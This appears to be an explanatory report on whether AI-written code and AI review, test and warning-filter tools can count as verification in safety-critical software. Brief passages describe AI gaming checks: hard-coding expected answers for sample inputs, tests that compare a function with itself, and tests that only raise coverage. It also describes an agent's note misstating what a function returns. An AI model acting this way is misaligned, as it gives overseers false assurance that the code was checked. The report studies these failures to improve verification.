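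Vendors' advice can also build reliance on unchecked AI output into the workflow. Camacho and Krilenko want developers to review and approve AI-proposed changes, but write that manual inspection "will still be important in key unit tests". If engineers inspect only the key tests, they rely on the rest without checking them. Camacho and Krilenko also suggest having the AI write new tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. If that code is a branch that implements no requirement, a test that merely enters it raises the coverage figure and removes the gap that could have alerted engineers to the branch.

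None of these changes appears in the plan, as a decision to skip reviews would. A quality auditor can look for them by comparing review times and faults found per thousand lines before and after the team adopted the AI. If review time halves and reviewers also find fewer faults, the code may have improved, or the reviewers may be checking it less carefully. The auditor can find out which by planting known faults in a sample of functions and counting how many the reviewers catch. The team can also withhold the agent's test results until each review is finished, so that reviewers can't cut a review short because the code passed.

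## Can human reviewers catch the errors in AI-written code?

Reviewers catch many errors in AI-written code, but experiments suggest they also miss many. A team that verifies everything its AI code generator writes needs people to compare the code with the requirements, check expected test results and justify untested branches. How far the team can rely on these reviewers depends on how well people check a machine's work, which aviation psychologists began to measure in the 1990s.

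### Two errors people make with automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept output, and to miss its errors, because it came from an automated system. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it.

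Both errors can happen in a review of the brake function. The reviewer makes a commission error if they approve code that returns the higher torque because the agent wrote in its note that the function returns the lower one. They make an omission error if they deal with three style problems listed by an AI review tool but don't notice that the code ignores an invalid signal.

### The flight simulator experiments

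In an experiment reported by Skitka, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and reported each waypoint they passed on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions.

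Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84% correct to about 89%. A team that adds an AI tool to its reviews could likewise find more faults in total but fewer of the faults the tool misses. The purpose of checking an AI code generator is to catch its mistakes, so the score on the tool's failures matters most.

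Students relied on the aid and made these errors even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must verify them, and a third was told about automation bias and how to avoid both errors. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

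| Remedy | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Unannounced events missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 | No significant difference |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 | No significant difference |
| Taught about automation bias | 2.59 | No significant difference |
| "Verify" beside each instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |

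Only the teaching about automation bias made a reliable difference, and the group that received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article on the crews.

Experienced pilots are also susceptible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed airline-style accountability demands on pilots used to computerised cockpits, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who honestly signs a statement that they checked the invalid-signal case could be making the same mistake.

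Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that organisations favour training and new procedures even though these don't address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

The simulator numbers don't transfer directly to code review, because a gauge in the simulator returned to normal after ten seconds, while a reviewer can reread a wrong line of code. The finding about remedies probably transfers better, since a project plan that includes "reviewers must verify AI output" relies on an instruction that had little effect in the simulator.

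### Experiments with programmers

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how many bugs people fix in a model's code. The 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three Java programs in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had introduced 12 bugs. They had 20 minutes for each program and could run the code, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Eleven of the 14 people who weren't told never realised that the code came from a model.

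Even the informed group left about 42% of the bugs in place. Professionals with more time would probably do better, but the participants knew they were looking for faults to repair, whereas a reviewer on a real project doesn't know whether a given function has one. Newer models make fewer of the crude mistakes in this study, such as giving a lion feathers, but one bug is still relevant. In a path-finding program, Copilot had hard-coded the expected answers for the sample inputs, and several participants assumed at first that the strange constants had a purpose.

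In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how professionals read it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

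Participants looked at labelled code for longer, spending about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a complex 25-line passage. But the label didn't change how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Long jumps suggest skimming and short ones close reading. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, though the eye-tracking data didn't confirm this.

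Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't score how many their participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra seconds helped. It does show that reviewers look for different things depending on what they believe about AI. Those who trusted it checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. One test manager, who believed that people make more logical errors than models, reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. A reviewer with that belief would be less likely to look for a reversed comparison in the brake function.

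### When the code doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of code review under heavy AI use. It covers 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software, and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before somebody merges it. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

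| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company more than doubled its output per developer, though He and colleagues attribute only part of that to AI, and their main estimate is about 1.5 times. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

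A careful reviewer may approve code without comment because they found nothing wrong, but the fall in human review is harder to explain that way. The fall doesn't seem to come from special leniency towards AI either. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were as likely to get a human review as the rest, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Reviewers were short of time for all pull requests. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

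Open-source projects show a similar gap. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61%, and AI tools were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. In projects with both kinds of author, however, their counts imply that a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. A person counts as taking part even if they only give an agent a command, such as "fix the formatting", without judging the code. Commands to an agent made up about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work, compared with under 2% on people's work.

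Human reviewers increasingly use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If a model summarises the brake function as "returns the lower of two torques", the reviewer has been given an answer before reading the code, as the students in the simulator were. If the model that wrote the code and the model that summarised it share a misreading, the error could then pass human review.

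### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's merge and revert rates changed little as review declined. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say these measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

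A merge rate can't measure the quality of review because the reviewers decide what gets merged. The rate would rise if they approved everything without reading it. A revert rate depends less on the reviewers, but it captures a fault only if somebody notices it, traces it to a change and undoes that change instead of writing a repair.

Whether anyone notices a fault depends on how much the software runs. A fault that appears on average once in 100,000 hours of operation has about a 97% chance of appearing within two weeks on 1,000 servers, but about a 0.3% chance on one test rig for a brake controller. A low revert rate is therefore some evidence that a busy web service has few faults, but almost no evidence that unreleased safety-critical software does. Faults that need a rare combination of conditions, such as an invalid signal during hard braking, would take even longer to appear.

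### How much can one engineer read?

AI can write code much faster than people can read it, as a software rewrite in May 2026 showed. The software, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser and isn't safety-critical. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of the company's unreleased models. At its peak, the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

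At the same reading rate of 150 lines an hour, one minute of peak output would take nearly nine hours to review. The experiment by Khojah and colleagues gives a faster pace of about 460 lines an hour, since participants had up to ten minutes for files that averaged 77 lines. That pace reflects the session's time limit, not a recommended speed. The table applies both rates to the original code and to the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust that Bun contained in July, and assumes eight hours of reading a day for 11 days.

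| Code to read | At 150 lines an hour | At 460 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 535,496 lines of Zig | 3,570 hours, or 41 reviewers | 1,164 hours, or 14 reviewers |
| 780,000 lines of Rust | 5,200 hours, or 60 reviewers | 1,696 hours, or 20 reviewers |

One engineer would have had to read about 6,100 lines an hour to cover the smaller amount in that time. Checking a translation also means reading the original, so the real work is greater. Sumner checked that AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and read a lot of the code himself alongside the original, but he doesn't claim to have read everything.

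The project relied mainly on its tests. Bun's existing suite of more than a million checks was written in a third language, so the team could run it on the new version. The new version passed on every platform before the merge. Even so, Sumner reports 19 known regressions (faults that the rewrite introduced), all since repaired.

Reviewers can catch some errors in AI-translated code by reading it, but they can miss others. In one case, a line of Zig and its Rust translation looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of statement from release builds, along with the function call inside it. The program worked in debug builds and failed in some release builds. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have approved the translation unless they knew about this difference between the languages. In another case, the model set a block size to 64 where the original used 2,048, and described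 the number as a placeholder in a comment. A reviewer who read the comment carefully could have caught the error.

Safety-critical projects rarely have Bun's advantages. A team writing a new brake function has no earlier version to compare it with and no existing set of a million checks, so it depends more on human reviewers.

### Which remedies work?

Labels have the most direct support, from a study by Tang and colleagues, but the gain was modest and the sample small. Khojah and colleagues found that labels made reviewers spend more time reading but not read more closely. They also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers who believed a patch came from a machine looked more at the tests and less at the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that projects with policies on AI use tend to have more disclosure and more extensive review discussions, though this may be because stricter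 projects adopt such policies more often. Labels also lose their value as a warning when nearly every change has one. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, roughly 90% of pull requests were labeled.

Smaller changes are easier to hold in mind, but splitting 3,000 lines into 50 changes still leaves 3,000 lines to read. It can also hide faults in how the pieces fit together, and some participants in Khojah and colleagues' study expected models to make mistakes there. Capping output does reduce the load. If a reviewer can read carefully for four hours a day at 150 lines an hour, the agent should generate no more than 600 lines a day per reviewer. This is similar to the recommendation by He and colleagues that organisations set targets for review coverage and depth alongside their targets for output.

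A second reviewer helps only if they work separately. In Skitka's experiment, both crew members watched the same screen with the same aid, and the second also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka also cites research in which people watching for flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone, apparently because each relied on the others. Two engineers who read the same AI summary and see each other's verdicts are in much the same position. Their reviews would be closer to independent verification if they started from the requirement, without the summary, and recorded their findings before comparing them.

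Reviewers can also write down the expected behaviour before they open the code. For the brake function with a limit of 250 newton-metres, a reviewer would note that a request for 200 should return 200, a request for 300 should return 250, and an invalid limit should return the safe value. The reviewer then compares the code with these answers instead of searching for something that looks wrong. None of these experiments tested the practice on code. The support is indirect and comes from students without an aid, who had to look for themselves and missed almost none of the events that aided students missed. Five of Khojah and colleagues' participants did something similar when they treated the prompt in the label as a requirement and checked the code against it. On a safety-critical project, reviewers should use the approved requirement, since the prompt may already misstate it.

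Seeding code with known faults measures how well reviewers catch errors, though it doesn't directly improve the review. Suppose an auditor plants 50 faults and the reviewers find 40. Their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. If they also found 30 real faults, an estimated seven or eight remain, with a range of about four to 15. The planted faults have to resemble the generator's real ones, so the auditor should copy them from the project's fault log. Reversed comparisons and misplaced conditions are better choices than spelling mistakes. The auditor must also remove every planted fault afterwards, and reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

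### What a human check is worth as evidence

A signed review record shows that a named person approved a particular version, but not how many faults that person would have caught. With a measured catch rate, the team can at least calculate what the review contributes.

If 100 AI-written functions are faulty and reviewers catch 58% of them, about the rate at which Tang and colleagues' informed group fixed bugs, 42 remain. Tests that catch 90% of faults would then leave about four, provided they are no worse at finding the faults that reviewers miss. But suppose 40 of the 100 faults are subtle. Reviewers might catch 20% of those and 83% of the others, while tests catch 78% of the subtle ones and 98% of the others. The average catch rates would still be about 58% and 90%, but about seven faulty functions would survive.

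Under ISO 26262, a measured catch rate bears directly on the TD rating, and a 58% rate alone would be a poor basis for TD1. DO-178C's exemption for tools with verified output, by contrast, doesn't depend on any measurement of how well reviewers perform. An overloaded reviewer who approves 6,000 lines an hour can therefore produce a record that looks the same as a careful reviewer's, unless the authority asks how long the review took and what it found.

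## Can AI reviewers, test generators and warning filters count as verification?

A team short of human reviewers can have another model do some of the checking, which doesn't get tired. Whether this counts as verification depends on what the team does when the model finds no problems.

Suppose engineers review the whole brake function, run its tests and read every analyser warning, and an AI reviewer also examines the function. If the AI reviewer flags a reversed comparison, an engineer can look at that line and confirm the fault. If it flags nothing, the engineers still do all their usual checks, so the team claims no credit for the tool. But if engineers read only the functions that the AI reviewer flags, they are relying on it instead of reviewing the rest, and the team needs evidence of how often it misses faults.

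The same distinction applies to AI tools that write tests or sort warnings. Teams can check the findings a tool reports, but if it misses a problem, there is no finding to check.

### Code review

An AI reviewer receives a proposed change, often with related files, and writes comments on it. Some systems then have the model criticise and revise its own comments.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on the pull requests that had introduced 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects. Three language models judged whether any of a system's comments identified the bug. The best two systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with a self-criticism step, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewer for its useful comments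 could therefore get one that misses most bugs.

The best two systems found nearly half of the high-severity bugs. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than real review in one respect, because a model had removed bugs it classified as impossible for a reviewer to infer from the code change. Few of the remaining bugs depend on outside knowledge. The test set also contains no C code, and 63 of its 174 bugs come from one web framework, Django.

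False alarms are the other problem. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports that some combinations of review tool and model made more than seven invalid comments per pull request on average. By contrast, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 commented cautiously in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of review over several rounds, and missed many defects as a result.

False alarms also make a clean report less informative. Suppose 200 of 10,000 functions are faulty, and the AI reviewer flags a third of the faulty functions and 30% of the sound ones. It passes 133 faulty functions and 6,860 sound ones, so 1.9% of the functions it passes are faulty, compared with 2% before the review. Even with no false alarms, the figure would be 1.3%. Pereira and colleagues therefore advise teams to use these agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes to merge.

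Models have similar weaknesses when they review safety documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The reviews were often useful, but some were too generic to act on or contained invented problems.

### Test generation

A model that writes a test has to choose inputs and state the expected result. Choosing inputs is easier, because a tool can measure which code they exercise. The expected result has to come from a test oracle, which can't be the code under test.

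Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, slides from the assurance-software company Astra Labs, gives an example of a generated test that takes its expected value from the code it is testing. An engineer asks a model for unit tests of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calls the function with the reading 1000 and compares the result with an "expected" value from a helper, which calls the same function with the same reading. The two values match no matter what the function computes, so the test can never fail. The log records a pass, and the coverage report counts the lines as tested. The helper's name in the slide reveals the problem, but a model could just as easily name it "expected temperature".

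The model can also derive a test's expected value from faulty code. The table shows three tests of a brake function whose comparison is reversed.

| Requested torque (Nm) | Limit (Nm) | Result the requirement demands | Result the faulty code returns | Expected value copied from the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 250 | 250 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 | 250 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| 300 | Invalid | Safe value | Safe value | Safe value |

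These three tests exercise every branch, so coverage is 100% with either set of expected values. All three pass with the copied values, but two fail with the values from the requirement, even though the inputs are the same.

This matters most when a team tells an agent to raise structural coverage. The agent reads the code and works backwards to inputs that reach each untested branch. Models can be useful for this search, and the team doesn't have to trust them, because the coverage analyser shows whether the branch ran. But a test written only to fill a coverage gap can hide a missing requirement or unrequested code. Once the model finds an input that reaches the branch, an engineer should look for the requirement that defines the correct result before anyone adds the test.

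Mutation testing can expose some worthless tests. It makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "<" in place of ">". It then runs the tests on every mutant and reports the share that fail at least one test. The self-referring temperature test misses every wrong conversion, because its helper calls the same mutated function and gets the same wrong answer.

Copied values can still pass this check. If the original brake function has the reversed comparison, one mutant will contain the correct comparison. That mutant returns 250 where the test expects 300, so the test rejects the correct code and the program counts the mutant as detected. Mutation testing therefore shows whether tests respond to changes in the code, but not whether they expect the right results.

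Some mutants also behave the same as the original. Changing ">" to ">=" in a correct limiter makes no difference, because either torque is the right answer when the two are equal. No test can detect that mutant, so somebody has to decide which undetected mutants reveal a weak test. If a model makes that decision and engineers read only the mutants it selects, the team is relying on the model as another filter.

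### Sorting static-analysis warnings

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 433 static-analysis warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which only 105 pointed to real bugs. Tencent's developers spend about ten minutes on a warning in each round of inspection, so a filter that removed most of the false warnings would save them a lot of time.

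Suppose an analyser raises 1,000 warnings on a brake controller, and 30 are real. An AI filter keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 80% of the 970 false ones:

- real warnings kept: 0.95 × 30 = 28.5
- false warnings left: 0.20 × 970 = 194
- warnings to read: 28.5 + 194 ≈ 222
- real warnings lost: 30 − 28.5 = 1.5, so one or two

At ten minutes per warning, the filter cuts the engineers' reading from about 167 hours to 37. About 99.8% of its dismissals are correct, but dismissing all 1,000 warnings unread would be correct 97% of the time.

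The team that uses the filter has to justify losing the one or two real defects, even if a vendor supplied the filter. The engineers who read the remaining 222 warnings don't review the ones it dismissed. In aviation, the applicant would have to persuade the authority that using the filter gives at least as much confidence as having engineers read every warning. In a car project, the team would have to identify a later check that would catch the dismissed defects, or qualify the filter.

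In a fair comparison, engineers might still find more real defects with the filter, because people also dismiss real warnings, especially in a long list of false ones. If engineers would recognise 85% of the real defects among 1,000 warnings, they would need to recognise about 89.5% of those in the short list to find as many (0.85 ÷ 0.95). A shorter list might make that possible, but the team would have to measure it. Du and colleagues treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so they couldn't measure how many real defects people dismissed.

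When measured, filters have discarded many more real defects than this example assumes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, explain why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one. A model can confirm a bug by finding one execution that triggers it, but to dismiss the warning it has to rule out every such execution.

In one example, an earlier AI filter and human reviewers both missed a bug in the audio code of an Android phone. The program rejects any count above 16 and then writes that many values into an array with 16 places. The check makes a warning about the write look false, but the count is a 64-bit number, and a large negative value passes the check. When the program converts −(2³² − 17) to 32 bits, the result is 17, and the program writes past the end of the array.

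Li and colleagues tested filters on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters dismissed between 11 and 18 of the real bugs. Codex, a coding agent, dismissed 11 when instructed to avoid dismissing real bugs and to keep a warning when in doubt, and 18 without those instructions.

They then built EVIDENT, in which the model can't dismiss warnings itself. The model writes a small C program that reproduces the conditions around a warning, and a conventional analyser, Frama-C/Eva, decides whether the error can occur there. The inputs must cover the full range of their data types, and further checks test for signs that the program omits part of the route to the error. EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs.

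The restrictions kept the system from losing more bugs. When the model could choose the input ranges and the checks were off, the system lost nine bugs, mostly because the model chose ranges that were too narrow. When GPT-5.5 saw the analyser's results but made the final decision itself, it lost four.

The table applies the measured rates to the example of 1,000 warnings. It shows the size of the trade-off but doesn't rank the filters, because the two studies used different code and different kinds of warning.

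| Filter | False warnings dismissed | Real warnings kept | Left to read, of 1,000 | Real defects lost, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed filter in the example | 80% | 95% | 222 | 1 or 2 |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 (Du and colleagues) | 94% | 88% | 85 | About 4 |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o (Du and colleagues) | 98% | 75% | 42 | 7 or 8 |
| BugLens with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 79% | 65% | 220 | 10 or 11 |
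| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs (Li and colleagues) | 77% | 73% | 246 | About 8 |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 64% | 100% | 382 | None in the test |

BugLens dismisses nearly the same share of false warnings as the assumed filter, but it loses about seven times as many real ones. EVIDENT lost none of the real bugs in its test, but there were only 40. Even if those bugs were independent, the true loss rate could be as high as 7%, or two lost defects in the example. They weren't fully independent, since 39 came from one detector's warnings about two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks cover only certain mistakes in the small programs.

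Spot checks of the dismissed warnings would rarely reveal that real ones were lost. If the filter in the example dismissed 778 warnings, two of them real, an engineer who reread 100 at random would have only about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the two.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A model that reviews its own code may repeat its misreading of the requirement, a common-cause error affecting both the code and its review. Using another company's model as the reviewer may not prevent this, because the two models may still make the same mistakes.

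Engineers met this problem long before language models, with N-version programming. Separate teams write several versions of a program, all the versions run together, and the majority's answer is used. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and accepting any answer that both gave, so that they wouldn't have to work out the expected results.

Both ideas assume that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that contradicted this assumption. Students at two universities each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests before the run of a million. Six versions never failed in that run, and the others all gave the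 right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but not always in limited precision. The specification wasn't to blame. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the same faults as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, the faults that survive a project's early checks are the ones a second checker is most likely to miss.

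Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done. The two had never claimed that the method was useless, only that analysts who assume that the versions fail independently will overestimate its reliability.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through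 all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Switching products helped only a little. When two programs had both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent product and 55% of pairs from different products. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so some combinations of products avoid the common mistake, but a team can't tell in advance which ones.

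Majority voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs in each language failed together. This suggests that voting removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

Studies of other tasks also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right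 on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of those legal questions, so it matters how a team combines AI reviewers. If engineers investigate whatever any model flags, each extra model can add findings, but also more false alarms. If the team skips a review because most of the models found nothing, it will miss the errors that those models all overlooked. Even in the first case, extra models don't always help. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compared five models on code review, found no improvement from combining them.

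A team therefore can't multiply the error rates of its generator, AI reviewer and AI-written tests to work out how many faulty functions pass both checks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at failure rates as low as life-critical software needs.

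### Could measured performance support TQL-5?

In his slides, Charrier asks whether anyone can estimate how many false positives and false negatives an AI tool will produce. Teams can, with less work than it takes to measure an AI code generator, because they can plant the faults themselves. A script could create 3,000 mutants of approved functions, each with one changed line, then run the AI reviewer on each and check whether it named that line. If it caught 2,700, its catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 91%. The team would also have to run the reviewer on the unchanged functions to count false positives, since a tool that flagged every line would catch every mutant.

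That interval describes mutants, though, and real faults can be much harder to find. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the models had an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic samples but 0.066 on real pull requests. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The size of the changes may explain part of the drop, because scores were also about 15 times higher on small changes than on large ones. Even so, mutation programs can easily plant a reversed operator, but they don't produce a function that waits for three invalid readings because a model misunderstood the requirement.

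The planted faults should therefore include real ones from the project's fault log, as in a test of human reviewers. The bugs in the test by Pereira and colleagues came from the history of open-source projects, so the results don't show how well a model finds errors made by AI models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to measure how often different models' programs fail together. A team could adapt it to compare its generator with the model that writes its tests.

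Real faults are scarce, however. To show with 95% confidence that a warning filter keeps at least 95% of real warnings, a team has to test it on 59 real warnings without losing any, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. If 3% of warnings are real, engineers first have to inspect nearly 2,000 warnings to find those 59. Even a filter that keeps 99% of real warnings would fail this test about 45% of the time.

Qualifying a language model under DO-330 may be feasible for a TQL-5 tool with a narrow job, although Seres says it is currently not feasible for language models. The tool's operational requirement could be a measured catch rate on planted faults. The team could also measure how many of the same faults engineers catch under normal working conditions, to compare the tool with the work it replaces. The authority would also need evidence on errors the tool shares with the generator. No list of planted faults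 would be convincing for a general AI reviewer, because it replaces a person's judgement about any possible departure from the requirements.

A filter for one type of warning has a better chance. Du and colleagues found that most of the AI methods worked best on divide-by-zero warnings and worst on null pointers. A team could pin the filter's model version and require it to keep at least 95% of the real divide-by-zero warnings from one version of one analyser. Showing that it does would take more evidence than the study provides, because Tencent's data contained only 19 real divide-by-zero defects. Engineers would still have to read every other type of warning themselves.

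## Can the checker be qualified instead of the generator?

EVIDENT, the warning filter that lost none of the real bugs in its test, lets a model propose which warnings to dismiss but leaves each decision to a conventional analyser. Teams can divide the work of writing code in the same way. An untrusted producer, such as an AI code generator, supplies a function with evidence that it is correct. The team qualifies only a small, fixed checker, which checks the evidence against a specification, an exact statement of what the function must do, and accepts or rejects the function.

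Qualifying the checker instead of the generator works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying 7,919 by 6,841 on paper takes a minute or two. Recovering the two numbers from their product, 54,173,879, takes much longer, but anyone can check the result without knowing how somebody found it.

Designers build checkers to reject a function whenever the evidence is incomplete, because rejecting a correct function wastes the team's time, while accepting a faulty one may let the fault into the product.

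Because the checker examines every function, the team doesn't need to estimate the generator's average error rate. The generator's random sampling and silent updates don't weaken the evidence for a function that the checker has accepted. A manufacturer that went through 15 models in 30 years could keep the same qualified checker throughout. An AI reviewer may misread something the same way as the generator because both learned from similar text, but a fixed checker avoids this risk because it isn't trained.

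### What counts as evidence?

George Necula described a general form of the idea in his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. A computer that receives code from an untrusted source publishes a safety policy, for example that the code never reads memory outside its own area. The source sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer uses the code and the policy to derive a logical formula that guarantees safety if it is true, then checks that the proof establishes the formula. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof will normally fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too. The guarantee depends on the policy and the receiver's checking software, but not on the code's author or the author's compiler.

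Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq separate generating from checking in the same way, for both mathematics and software. A person, a search program or a language model builds a proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the proof can be found by guesswork.

Verification languages build the specification into the program. Dafny is a language designed for this purpose, Verus adds it to Rust, and SPARK is a subset of Ada with a long record in aerospace. For the brake function, let *r* be the requested torque, *m* the limit and *t* the result. When the limit signal is valid, the specification is

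t ≤ r and t ≤ m and (t = r or t = m)

Suppose the code returns *r* if r < m, and *m* otherwise. The verifier generates one formula for each path:

- if r < m, then r ≤ r and r ≤ m and (r = r or r = m);
- if r ≥ m, then m ≤ r and m ≤ m and (m = r or m = m).

Both formulas are true for all numbers, so the proof covers every input, not only the tested ones. If the comparison were reversed, the code would return *r* when r > m, and the verifier would have to show that r ≤ m in that case. A request of 300 with a limit of 250 is a counterexample, so the verifier would reject the function.

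An automatic solver handles formulas this simple without help. For longer programs, the solver needs hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, or a lemma, which is a smaller fact used to prove the main one. Supplying these hints is most of the work in a proof, and it is the part AI can take over. Automation also makes the checker larger, since the team has to trust both the program that derives the formulas and the solver.

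### Checking one translation at a time

Translation validation checks each run of a translator instead of proving the translator correct for every input. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed with Coq, uses it for register allocation. This step decides which variables occupy the processor's few registers, the fast slots that hold the values it is working on, at each moment. Finding a good assignment is hard, and CompCert leaves it to a program that nobody has proved correct. A validator then checks the result. CompCert's developers proved in Coq that if the validator accepts an assignment, the code behaves the same as it did before allocation.

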